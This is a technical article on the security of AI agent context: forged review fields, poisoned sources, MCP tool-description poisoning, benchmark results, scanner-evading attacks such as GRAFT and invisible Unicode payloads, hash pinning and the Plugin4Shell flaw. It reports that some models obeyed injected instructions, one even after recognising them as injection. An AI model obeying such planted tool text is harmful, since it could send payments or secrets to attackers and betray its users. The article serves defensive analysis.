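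The receipt is also a weak point, because if the agent passes it to the attester, a manipulated agent could run one query and report another. An attester can guard against this by looking up the job number in the database's own records. The scheme doesn't require a signature, although in software security an attestation usually means a signed statement.

Attestation and verification are separate checks. Keller's entry under "verified" records that Keller found the rate matched the policy at the time, and it stays in the file. An attester's verdict covers one run, and the software doesn't write it back into the bundle. As PPC Land points out, an outdated definition can pass attestation, and a newly verified definition still needs attestation on every run.

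### Forging a review

Suppose an attacker gains write access to the bundle, perhaps through a clerk's account, and changes the rate from €0.40 to €4.00. Under the version 0.2 rule, the attacker doesn't have to touch the frontmatter. Keller's entry from September is still there, so the file remains human-reviewed. If the file had no review, the attacker could create one by adding a single line:

```
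  - { by: human:keller, at: 2026-12-01T09:00:00Z }
```

Keller receives no notification. The line has the same form as a real confirmation, so a reader who has only the file cannot tell them apart.

A signature by Keller, or a digest that readers obtained from somewhere else, would expose the change. PPC Land reported in August that the format had no authentication, authorization or provenance signing. Version 0.3 doesn't appear to change this. McVeety and Hormati's summary of the additions covers conformance rules, trust tiers, licensing, ways to retire and move files, extensions and versioning, but not signatures or digests. Tiers that account for later edits should help when an honest agent updates a file and records the date, but an attacker can backdate the edit or postdate the review.

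In June 2026, an outside contributor, therealfatleeadama, proposed a change to the specification, *okf*, which would warn readers that the format has no built-in guarantee of authenticity. It would also require software to treat everything in a bundle as untrusted data and never as instructions. That requirement concerns authority, which none of the format's review fields covers.

Publishers can add signatures themselves, because the format allows extra fields. Lemma, a company that sells verification technology, announces an open-source extension for this in *From readable knowledge to verifiable knowledge*. The extension adds a field with a SHA-256 digest of the text and the publisher's signature over both the text and the frontmatter. If an attacker changes the rate, the signature no longer matches, and the checking software reports a failure.

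But software that doesn't support the extension ignores the field, and a file without it is still valid. The attacker can therefore delete the signature unless the host requires one. The signature is also the publisher's, so it confirms that the publisher included Keller's name but not that Keller agreed.

### What repository history adds

Companies can keep a bundle in a Git repository, which adds evidence that the file lacks. The history shows that somebody changed 0.40 to 4.00 in the same edit that added Keller's confirmation. The author's name in Git can be false, but the service that hosts the repository records which account uploaded the change and which account approved it. If the clerk's account did both, Keller's name in the file is probably a forgery.

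A company can turn this into an automatic check by having the hosting service require approval from Keller's account before accepting a change that adds "human:keller". The comparison command in *okf 0.2.5* helps because it reports when a file has moved from unverified to human-reviewed between two versions of a bundle. The check fails if the attacker controls Keller's account or can switch off the repository's rules.

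An agent that receives the bundle as an archive, without the repository, has none of this history. Bundles can include a change log called log.md, but an attacker who forges a review can also edit this file to add a matching entry. The same proposed change to the specification would make Git's history authoritative wherever it disagrees with log.md.

### A genuine review of a poisoned source

An attacker may not need write access to the bundle. Suppose the travel policy is on an internal wiki that every employee can edit, and an attacker changes the rate there to €4.00. That night an agent rebuilds the rate file. It copies the new rate correctly, cites the wiki page and records the time. In the morning, Keller opens the source, sees that the numbers match and approves the file.

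The source and review fields are now all accurate, since the agent wrote the file, Keller checked it, and the policy page is the true source. The page's usage count may even be high, because staff do consult it. A signature from Keller would also be genuine. Keller could have caught the error only by comparing the rate with something the attacker couldn't edit, such as the finance director's original decision, or by noticing that the rate had risen tenfold.

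Google's own sample software works similarly. McVeety and Hormati write that an agent first drafts a file for every table in a database, and a second pass then crawls documentation to add explanations and citations. The quality of the result depends on who can edit that documentation. Reviewers may also have thousands of files to check.

Attackers also don't need to plant much text to influence a model that searches a large collection. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) reported that five planted texts per question, among millions of others, led models to give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

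The "sources" field is more useful after someone discovers the poisoning. If every file cites what it came from, the company can list all the files that depend on the wiki page, directly or through other files, and check them again. The list will have gaps where an agent left out a source or recorded only a broad one such as "all queries in this project".

### ContextNest: version history and enforced approval

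ContextNest, a rival specification, also stores knowledge as markdown files with frontmatter, but it adds digests and an approval process. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a system in which software keeps every version of a file and links the versions in a chain. For version n, the software computes

chain hash(n) = SHA-256(chain hash(n − 1) : content hash(n) : n : editor(n) : time(n)).

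Each version's chain hash depends on the one before it. If someone changes the text, the editor's name or the date in version 3 of a five-version file, the stored hashes for versions 3, 4 and 5 no longer match, and a verification command can locate the first mismatch. Each time someone publishes a file, the system also records a checkpoint listing the current version of every published file and its chain hash. An auditor can use the checkpoint to reconstruct what the collection contained on a given day.

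The chain exposes careless tampering, but a determined attacker can get around it. SHA-256 requires no secret key, so an attacker who can write to the version history can change the rate and recompute all later hashes, and the new chain will pass verification. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access can change both content and hashes. The checkpoints do not solve this, because ContextNest can rebuild their log from the file histories, and an attacker could do the same from altered ones. To detect a complete rewrite, the company needs a copy of a recent checkpoint hash stored where the attacker cannot reach it.

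The approval process is a bigger improvement on a "verified" line that anyone can type. In ContextNest's governed mode, new files start as drafts, and agents receive only published files. The server requires a reviewer other than the author to approve publication. An attacker with one clerk's account can propose a rate of €4.00, but publishing it takes a second account or a reviewer who fails to notice. The threat model explicitly excludes a reviewer who approves false information.

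By default, however, the system is not in governed mode and approves new files automatically. A simple program that reads the files directly from disk also only distinguishes drafts from published files, without checking who approved them.

### What the ContextNest tests measured

Sulpovar and colleagues have not yet reported a test of tamper detection. They plan to try six kinds of tampering and expect to catch five of them every time by design. Their main experiment tested whether outdated documents mislead an agent. They took a small collection of invented company documents and added archived versions of six of them, each contradicting the current version on five facts. They asked 30 questions, one for each contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered from the documents it received, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers.

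The experiment compared three ways of choosing documents. The first, ContextNest's "selector", returns the published documents with particular tags. The other two used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. One BM25 search included the archive, and the other covered only current documents.

| How the system chose documents | Correct answers out of 30 | Average input tokens |
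|---|---|---|
| ContextNest selector | 29 | 215 |
| BM25 with archived versions | 28 | 655 |
| BM25 with current versions only | 27 | 725 |

The model gave one wrong answer when it was asked which error format the company's programming interfaces use. It received the archived standard and confidently described the old format. But the search that included the archive scored one answer higher than the search that excluded it, so the experiment doesn't show that removing old versions improved accuracy. Differences of one or two answers in 30 could easily be chance. Tags also helped the selector. On a question about serious incidents, the tags "runbook" and "incident" led it to the right document, which both BM25 searches missed. On a separate set of ten questions with no outdated documents, BM25 got nine right and the selector eight.

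The result is therefore weak evidence about security. It is also weak evidence about deliberate poisoning, since an attacker would write a false document to rank highly in a search and try to get it published as current. The clearest benefit was that the selector supplied about a third as much text. Sulpovar works for PromptOwl, the company that develops ContextNest, and the researchers call the test a demonstration of failure modes, not a benchmark.

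In a further experiment, the researchers ran 50 questions 20 times each on 1,060 invented documents, using a common approximate search that compares texts by meaning. For 40 of the questions, the search did not always return the same documents. The researchers caused some of this variation by rebuilding the search index in a different order every five runs, but real companies rebuild their indexes too. An investigator who repeats a search weeks after an error may therefore not find the document that misled the agent. ContextNest logs the exact version of every file an agent reads, which Git does not do. If the finance department discovers in December that the driving rate was wrong for three weeks, it can use such a log to find the claims to correct.

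## How MCP tool descriptions carry injected instructions

Skills and knowledge files are stored on disk, where a company can read them, keep a copy and check their history. An MCP server sends its text over a connection and can write new text for every request. In the expenses example, the payments firm describes its payment tool through an MCP server, so the company has no file to review.

### One payment, message by message

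Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, defines the messages between a server and a client, the component of the host that talks to that server. The €48 refund would take five steps:

1. The client sends a request called "tools/list".
2. The server replies with a definition of each tool it offers, such as the one below.
3. The host puts the definitions in the model's context, next to those from other servers and the employee's request.
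4. The model outputs the name "send_payment" with an amount and an account number, and the client sends these to the server in a "tools/call" request.
5. The server makes the payment and returns a text such as "Sent €48.00". The host adds this text to the context, and the model continues from there.

```
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Sends a refund to an employee.",
  "inputSchema": {
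    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount":  { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros" },
      "account": { "type": "string", "description": "Employee's account number" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "account"]
  }
}
```

The model uses text from the server at three points: the tool's description when it plans, the input descriptions when it fills in the inputs, and the result when it works out the next step. A malicious server can put an instruction in any of them. In the description of the "account" input, it could claim that every refund has to go through a clearing account first. In a result, it could report a false error and tell the agent to pay again to a different account. The false error would probably reach the model, because the specification advises clients to pass on tool errors to help models correct their own mistakes.

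### What the protocol attaches to a server's text

The core protocol attaches some metadata at each of the three points:

| Server's text | What comes with it |
|---|---|
| Tool description | The tool's name and, optionally, a display title, icons and hints about the tool's behaviour |
| Input descriptions | The inputs' names and data types, and which ones the tool requires |
| Tool result | Optionally, an intended audience, a priority and a date of last change |

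The server writes its own tool definitions, which have no standard field for an author, a version, a digest or a signature. Each reply should include the server's name and version, but the documentation of the official Python software, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, describes this field as "self-reported and unverified" and tells developers never to base security on it. Two servers can also use the same name. The specification tells clients to distrust the behaviour hints unless they come from a trusted server, and lets the client decide which servers to trust.

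With a remote server, an encrypted connection gives the host better evidence of where the text came from, because it shows which domain sent the reply. But once the host has copied the text into the context, the model has only the text and any label the host adds.

Tool results have a further problem because they often contain text the server got from someone else. If the payments server returns the contents of the hotel bill, the format doesn't require it to mark which words came from the hotel. The server can attach a file with an address, but it supplies that address itself, so the address doesn't prove where the file came from. A server can also publish a schema for its results, which lets the client check that "amount" is a number but not that the payment was received.

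### The release of 28 July 2026

The current version of MCP drops the handshake in which a client and a server exchanged names and capabilities at the start of each session, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). It also drops sessions themselves, and every request now carries the details the server needs. This makes large services easier to run, because any copy of a server can answer any request. The main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026).

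Under the changes, a server must no longer vary its tool list from one connection to another, although the list may still depend on the user's permissions and may change over time. The server should return the tools in a consistent order and must state how long a client may reuse its copy of the list (five minutes in the specification's example). A malicious server can ignore these rules, but when an honest server follows them, the company's security team and its employees get the same definitions if they have the same permissions and ask at the same time.

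The release also tightened the login rules. For example, clients must not share one login service's credentials with another. This protects the user's account, but a server the user has properly logged in to can still send a poisoned description. Servers may also now use any keyword from the current JSON Schema standard in their input schemas, which gives reviewers more kinds of field to check.

The list of changes has no entry on signing or hashing tool definitions. The warning about behaviour hints has not changed since the previous version, published in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The next version is due on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

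Most of the protection is therefore up to the host. The specification recommends that hosts show users which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, display a tool's inputs before sending them, and check results before the model gets them. A host that follows none of these recommendations still conforms to the protocol.

### How often models obey a poisoned description

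MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, was the first systematic attempt to measure tool poisoning. According to *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it has 1,497 malicious test cases built on 353 real tools from 45 working servers. Its developers tested 20 agents and found attack success rates of up to 72.8%. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced the tool call the attacker wanted, even if no software ran it.

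Shaikh and Montaruli tested agents by running their tool calls. They planted a secret in a folder and connected each agent to two MCP servers. One server had five ordinary tools for handling files and contacting web addresses. The other had poisoned tool definitions designed to make the agent send the secret to an address the researchers monitored. The user's request was always harmless. They tested every combination of 12 set-ups (eleven frameworks and OpenAI's interface), 18 models and 45 attacks, for a total of 9,720 tests. The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict.

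"Success" here covers different degrees of harm. The secret reached the monitored address in 255 tests, 2.8% of those with a verdict. In another 487, the agent contacted the address without sending the secret. In most of the remaining 1,371 successes, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which was designed to record the call without forwarding anything. The 2.8% is therefore too low an estimate of how often a real attacker would have obtained something.

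The choice of framework made little difference. In nine of the 12 set-ups, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the model had requested. None of the frameworks in the study inspects the contents of tool descriptions.

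The choice of model mattered far more. The tests ran from 22 to 24 July 2026 and gave these success rates for the attacker:

| Developer | Success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
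| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, with the three most recent all below 2%. But twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against the older Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a developer's investment in alignment matters more than a model's size or age. They also point out that all their attacks derive from published techniques, so a model may score well partly because its training included similar attacks.

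Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten tests, and in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

Success also depended on where the attacker put the instruction and how they worded it. The 26 attacks placed in tool descriptions worked in 29.2% of tests overall, excluding AG2. The simplest of these was a plain order beginning with "IMPORTANT". Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step worked in 66.0% of tests. Instructions in the behaviour hints worked in 24.3%, so a field meant to help the host judge a tool can also carry an attack.

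Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that looks for command-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained instructions to use a related tool instead. Such instructions are normal in tool descriptions, but many attacks also rely on them.

The two researchers sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library is meant to pass on the server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of the MCP development kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls. Each answer is reasonable for one component, but a company that combines all three components may have no check on tool descriptions.

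### Attacks designed to escape notice

The attacks in that study were fixed texts written by people. Two other teams used language models to improve poisoned descriptions automatically, and both got high success rates with text that scanners mostly missed.

Li and colleagues studied attacks like the one in the expenses example, where the description of the poisoned currency converter leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool, even though the agent never calls the converter. A log of the agent's actions shows only trusted tools, so an investigator has no obvious reason to suspect the converter.

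Li and colleagues' system used three models. One wrote candidate tool descriptions, another judged whether each looked malicious, and the third tried them on sample requests. The results went back to the first model for another round. The finished descriptions were tested on 548 MCPTox cases and nine models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. The Qwen3 models ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 12 settings. The automatic attacks beat MCPTox's hand-written ones in every setting, with success rates from 7.4% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

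Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable, raising the rate for the 32-billion-parameter version from 28.8% to 69.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they pay more attention to the poisoned text. Their results only partly support this, since the largest Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, was less vulnerable than the 32-billion version both with and without reasoning.

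Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 3.6% of the time in one study and 66.7% in the other. The automatic optimisation doesn't explain the gap, because MCPTox's hand-written attacks also succeeded 66.0% of the time on this model. The studies used different tasks, software and measures of success. Li and colleagues counted any call to the targeted tool, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli looked for evidence such as a call aimed at the attacker's address. A low attack success rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against a different kind of attack, and this applies to the Claude models' results too.

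The automatic attacks were also harder to detect. With o1-mini as the judging model, the scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the hand-written descriptions but only 1.0% of the optimised ones. A second detection method flagged 77.4% of the hand-written descriptions and 31.4% of the optimised ones.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, an attack on the inputs of a tool call. GRAFT rewrites a few words of an ordinary tool description so that the agent picks the attacker's tool and fills in a value the attacker has chosen. In the main example, a user asks for a summary of a report, and the altered description of a file reader leads the agent to open a private key instead. The tool's code does exactly what the call specifies, so an audit of the code would find nothing wrong.

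Earlier attacks could do this too, but they were conspicuous. One succeeded 81.2% of the time with descriptions of about 300 tokens, some 40 times the usual length, but only 31% of the time when Dai and colleagues limited the length. OpenAI imposes such a limit, rejecting descriptions of more than 1,024 characters. GRAFT's descriptions average 70 tokens. It finds the words in the original description that are closest in grammar and meaning to the targeted input, has a model rewrite the text there, and keeps the versions that work on sample requests. On the benchmark MCP Security Bench, it succeeded 95.32% of the time on average, and this rate didn't change when five filters screened the descriptions. GRAFT wrote the descriptions without access to the filters.

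Given these results, better scanners alone are unlikely to solve the problem. A scanner can look for text that resembles an attack, but a GRAFT description resembles ordinary documentation. Recognising that it is false requires knowing what the tool needs.

### What a person approves and what the model reads

Before an agent uses a new server, the host typically asks the user to approve it, and the user decides based on what the approval dialog displays. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) points out that the protocol does not require the dialog to match the text that the model receives. Some dialogs show only the tools' names.

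A tool description can hide text even when it is displayed in full. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that are invisible in mainstream programs. A model still receives the numbers for these characters. An attacker can therefore write a harmless visible sentence and follow it with an instruction in invisible characters. A reviewer would then approve the description without seeing the instruction.

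Rashidi used a real client and a malicious server to test eight ways to plant an instruction, through tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages and definitions that change after approval. In all eight, the attacker's content reached the point where a host would add it to the context. Four got past a simple keyword filter of the kind that clients use, but only one, which used invisible text, got past both the filter and a simulated approval screen. The results were the same with three Python libraries for building servers, which suggests that the weakness is in the protocol rather than in one developer's code.

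The experiment did not involve a language model, so it shows what text would reach a model, not whether the model would obey it. The evidence on obedience is reassuring so far. Shaikh and Montaruli included attacks with other kinds of invisible character, and none of their 209 tests succeeded. But models could become better at reading such text, possibly through the same training that makes them more capable.

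Reviewers can also miss instructions in plain view. In one of Rashidi's cases, a tool called "verify_session" has a harmless description, but its only input is described as the whole conversation, including any passwords and keys. In another, a unit converter's description contains a rule for using a separate email tool, so someone who checks the email tool finds nothing unusual. In a third, the tool has a dangerous default setting but no suspicious wording.

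Rashidi recommends that approval screens show a visible mark for every character they can't display, or that hosts reject definitions containing such characters. Either measure is easy to implement and would close the gap for invisible text. Hosts should also tie each tool name to the server that supplied it and ask the user to confirm risky default values. A signature on the definition would not help here, because an attacker can validly sign a description that contains invisible text. None of the eight attacks triggered a new request for approval, even when the definition changed after the user had accepted it. A host can detect such a change only if it has kept a digest or copy of the original.

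### Writing the description from the code

In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the server's description of a tool with one their software writes from the tool's source code. They reason that the code determines what the tool does, whatever the tool's author claims.

A tool description can also influence an agent's choice of tool merely by exaggerating. Ye and colleagues give a real case involving two servers that look up programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. The description of exa-mcp-server says its results are of the "highest quality" and urges models to use it for any task that involves code, so an agent may choose it even when the user has asked for Context7. The description contains no malicious instruction for a scanner to find.

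TRUSTDESC works in three stages. It first finds the code that runs when an agent calls the tool and removes code that the tool can never reach. Servers often share code between tools. For example, one paper-search tool uses a shared function that can filter by year, but the tool never passes it a year. A model given all the code might wrongly report that the tool has a year filter.

In the second stage, a language model writes a description from the remaining code. An attacker could try to influence this model too, so the software first deletes all comments, shortens long names to 20 characters and removes promotional words such as "best" from the names.

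The third stage tests the description. A model turns each checkable claim into a small task, an agent performs the task with the real tool, and another model compares the outcome with the claim. According to one draft, a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to formulas. The test produced an error, so TRUSTDESC corrected the description to require the sign.

Ye and colleagues tried this on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Across 208 tasks, agents succeeded 4.3% more often on average with the new descriptions than with the originals. Generating a description with Gemini 3 Flash took 26 seconds and cost $0.013, and using the new descriptions added about 4% to the cost of running a task. A company with a few hundred tools could therefore easily afford the new descriptions.

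The security results are more mixed. The researchers made inferior copies of tools and let them compete for selection. With TRUSTDESC, agents chose a copy with two main functions disabled 14.5% of the time and one with a single function disabled 18.8% of the time. But they chose a copy without its security checks 41.6% of the time, so the new descriptions did much less to steer agents away from an unsafe tool than from a broken one. The researchers also attacked TRUSTDESC by putting misleading names in the code and refining them over 15 rounds. The attack succeeded between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time. That is still a serious problem, although the researchers call the result resilient because the rate did not keep rising.

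TRUSTDESC should work well against GRAFT, since a value planted in the original description has no counterpart in the code. Its tests did not include GRAFT, which appeared seven months later. The method assumes that the code is not malicious and leaves detecting malicious code to malware scanners. It also relies on existing defences to catch outright instructions hidden in the code. So far it handles only Python and TypeScript.

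TRUSTDESC's most important limit is that it needs the server's source code. The payments firm runs its server remotely, so the company has only the description that the firm sends. If the company ran an open-source payments server on its own machines, it could generate the descriptions itself instead of depending on the author's wording. Even then, the new description would replace the server's text at only two of the three points where that text reaches the model. The third is the results of each call, which would still enter the context as the server wrote them.

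## Hashes and version pins

The company in the expenses example can't stop the payments firm's server from sending a new tool description, but its host can notice that the description has changed. To do that, the host pins the text in five steps:

1. Put the content into a canonical form, a fixed way of writing it down, so that the same content always gives the same bytes.
2. Compute the digest of those bytes.
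3. Store the digest when someone approves the content.
4. Compute the digest again each time the content is about to enter the model's context.
5. If the two digests differ, block the content or ask for approval again.

A lockfile holds the pins for everything a developer has installed. Under trust on first use, the host stores a digest of whatever it receives at first contact. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) recommends this method for MCP clients, which would pin each remote server's address and each package's digest and show the user any deviation. The method doesn't require anyone to vouch for the content, but it protects only against changes made after first contact.

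MCP itself requires none of these steps. A server can send a notice that its tool list has changed, but as Rashidi points out, the notice only prompts the client to refresh its copy. It doesn't require the client to ask the user again, and a malicious server can choose not to send it.

### Pinning a tool definition

The payments server sends the definition of "send_payment" in JSON, a text format in which the order of named fields and the spacing between them don't affect the meaning. If the server changes the order of "account" and "amount", the definition means the same thing but its digest is completely different. The host therefore sorts the fields and removes optional spacing before it computes the digest.

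Two programs that compare digests must use the same canonical form. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that stripped whitespace from server descriptions before hashing them. A second program hashed the raw text and wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed.

A canonical form can also discard too much. If the host dropped invisible characters before hashing, an attacker could add an invisible instruction after approval and the digest would still match. The safe rule is to give the model only text that the digest covers.

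The digest must therefore cover the whole definition: the name, the description, the display title, the behaviour hints and the full schemas, including the description and default value of every input. A pin on the main description alone would miss an instruction that the server later adds to the description of the "account" input. The host should also pin the list of tools, because a newly added currency converter tool can misdirect payments while the definition of "send_payment" stays the same.

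With these pins, the rug pull from the first section fails. The definitions the server sends in June don't match the digests from March, so the host can stop them before the model receives them.

### Pinning a skill folder

For a skill, the host can compute a digest for each file, list the file paths with their digests in path order, and compute one digest of the list. The result changes if anyone edits, adds, removes or renames a file. A pin on SKILL.md alone would leave the scripts unprotected. If the folder contains a link to another file, the digest should cover the link's target path, so that nobody can swap an ordinary file for a link to a password file unnoticed. Packages that a script downloads need their own pins.

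In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe applying this method to all 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages on their company's main agent machine. None of them previously had a pin for the whole package. A nightly check now takes about six seconds and sends an alert listing each file added, removed or modified.

Alfred and Bob tested the check on ten prepared cases, and it gave the right result every time. In one, they added a single line to a skill's instructions. In another, they edited a file without changing its size and faked its timestamp. In a third, they changed nothing, and the check correctly raised no alert. An older scan, which looks only at configuration files such as AGENTS.md, missed the planted skills.

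The perfect score mostly confirms that the script works as intended, since any edit to a file changes its digest. The same people wrote the check and the attacks, they ran both on one machine, and none of the cases involved a skill that fetches its instructions from elsewhere. The check also only sends alerts, and it runs nightly, so an agent could use a skill altered just after a scan for almost a day before anyone heard about it. A host could close that gap by checking the digest whenever it loads a skill.

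### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents often install plugins from Git repositories. A marketplace can pin each plugin to a commit (a saved snapshot of the repository) by giving the commit's 40-character identifier, which is also its digest.

On 17 September 2026 the security firm AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in four widely used products. *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the request return different code without breaking the hash function, and the agent would still record a successful installation of the pinned commit.

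The attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, or the new owner of a repository. The agent could install the swapped code without the user clicking on anything. That code then ran with the same access to files and systems as the employee using the agent.

Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) give the same account of the fixes, which stood as follows in late September:

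| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; the discoverers verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

According to Constantin, the fix is one line of code that checks which commit is on disk and aborts the installation unless it matches the pin. That line has to be in the agent, so a marketplace could not fully protect its users even if it had reviewed and pinned every plugin correctly.

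Users also had little chance to learn of the danger from the vendors. Digital Matters found no mention of the fix in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 and reported that GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as immune to later repository changes. As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory.

AIR estimates that millions of agents are vulnerable, which is a measure of exposure rather than of attacks. Its earlier research suggests that attackers can often get control of a repository, reporting 925 skills hijacked through their repositories and 134,000 agents affected. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it benefits from alarm about such flaws. But OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0 includes an entry about verifying plugin commits, which supports AIR's central finding.

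### What a matching digest can miss

A skill that was already malicious at approval passes every later check. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) says of lockfiles in general that a hash can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes".

Pins also don't help with text that first appears while the agent is working, because the host has no earlier digest to compare it with. Examples include a hotel bill and the product list that the "money-radar" skill fetched from its publisher.

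A remote server can also change what a tool does and leave its definition alone. The payments firm could keep the description "Sends a refund to an employee" and start sending part of each refund elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, try to detect such changes by pinning a tool's behaviour. At approval, their software sends the tool up to 512 test inputs and stores the responses. Later it repeats a secret random selection of the tests and compares the new responses with the stored ones. If the tool now behaves differently on a share d of inputs, the chance that at least one of m tests reveals the change is

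1 − (1 − d)^m.

For a change that affects 5% of inputs, eight tests have a 34% chance of hitting it and 64 tests have a 96% chance.

Some legitimate tools give varying responses, so the software tolerates small differences. In a trial where it ran every stored test, it still accepted changes to one input in twenty on 14 of 22 local tools. Chen and colleagues then added stricter rules, which rejected every replacement whose responses differed from the stored ones by more than the original tool's normal variation. One of these rules also rejected every legitimate update they tried that changed the tool's answers.

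They also tested the method with an agent on 16 tasks, simulating an attacker who had replaced the servers. Wrong values from the altered tools reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors all came from two tools whose stored tests did not cover the altered behaviour. The benchmark scored every task as a success either way, so a company that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the wrong values.

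This method works better for tools that look things up than for tools that take actions. Each test actually runs the tool, so the researchers restrict testing to read-only tools and isolated copies. The expenses company can't realistically send hundreds of trial payments, and if the payments firm offered a test account, a malicious server could detect it and work normally during the tests. A tool that returns normal responses while secretly copying data to an attacker would also pass.

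A pinned version number guarantees even less than a digest. Chen and colleagues repeated tests over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 public servers whose versions they had pinned, and seven tools changed their responses. Three were weather tools with updated content, and one recommended documentation pages. The other three changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation, because a development kit they relied on accepted a range of versions of another library. None of the changes looked malicious, but the last three show that unpinned dependencies can change a tool's behavior even when its version number stays the same.

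### How often honest publishers change things

Someone has to attend to a pin whenever an honest publisher changes the pinned content. The most direct figures for tool definitions come from *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools that a server started with and removed another 22.1%, so more than half of the original pins would have stopped matching at some point. These are totals over each server's history, which averages 18 versions, so they don't give a monthly rate.

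The official MCP registry can't supply that rate either. Kraishan collected all 72,606 version records in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. It does store each server's short description, packages and remote addresses. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these, and 40.6% had rewritten a description or changed a destination without changing any identifier.

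In 370 cases, the server's remote address had changed to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish them from a takeover. Pinning the address would at least flag the change.

Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, including 3.3% whose description changed. This description is a summary of up to 100 characters and is separate from the tool descriptions. At the 11.9% rate, a company that uses 20 servers would see two or three entries change in a month. The number of approval requests could be higher or lower, because tool definitions may change at a different rate.

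Changes are also very unevenly distributed. About three-quarters of servers never changed during the study, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Simple projections therefore overestimate how many servers will change. Compounding the typical daily rate of change over 30 days predicts 35.8%, three times the measured share. Rechecking only the most active 5% would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions change next, so Bharti recommends a fresh review whenever a description's digest changes. Computing a digest takes so little processing that it can be done for every server.

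### Asking again or waiting

If the host asks employees to approve every change, most requests will be for harmless edits, and employees may start accepting them without reading them. The company can reduce this burden by having its security team decide once for everyone and by showing only the words that changed. Kraishan proposes that the registry store tool definitions, publish machine-readable comparisons between versions, and require fresh consent for a move to a new host.

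Accepting small edits automatically would be unsafe, since an attack like GRAFT needs only a few changed words. A hash mismatch also doesn't show who made the change. Establishing that requires a signature.

Another option is to wait before trusting an update, in the hope that someone else discovers any attack first. Alfred and Bob refuse to renew a pin until the changed package has been on the machine for 14 days, unless someone overrides the rule and records a reason. The override matters because waiting delays security fixes as well as attacks. Their nightly check doesn't block anything, so someone has to restore the old copy to keep the agent from using the new one during the wait.

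Waiting works less well for remote servers. The company can keep using its old copy of a skill for two weeks, but it can't make the payments firm keep running its old software. The host could keep giving the model the old, approved description, but payments would fail if the firm had changed the required inputs. The company also can't count on other customers to find an attack, because a malicious server can send the altered description to one customer and the original to everyone else.

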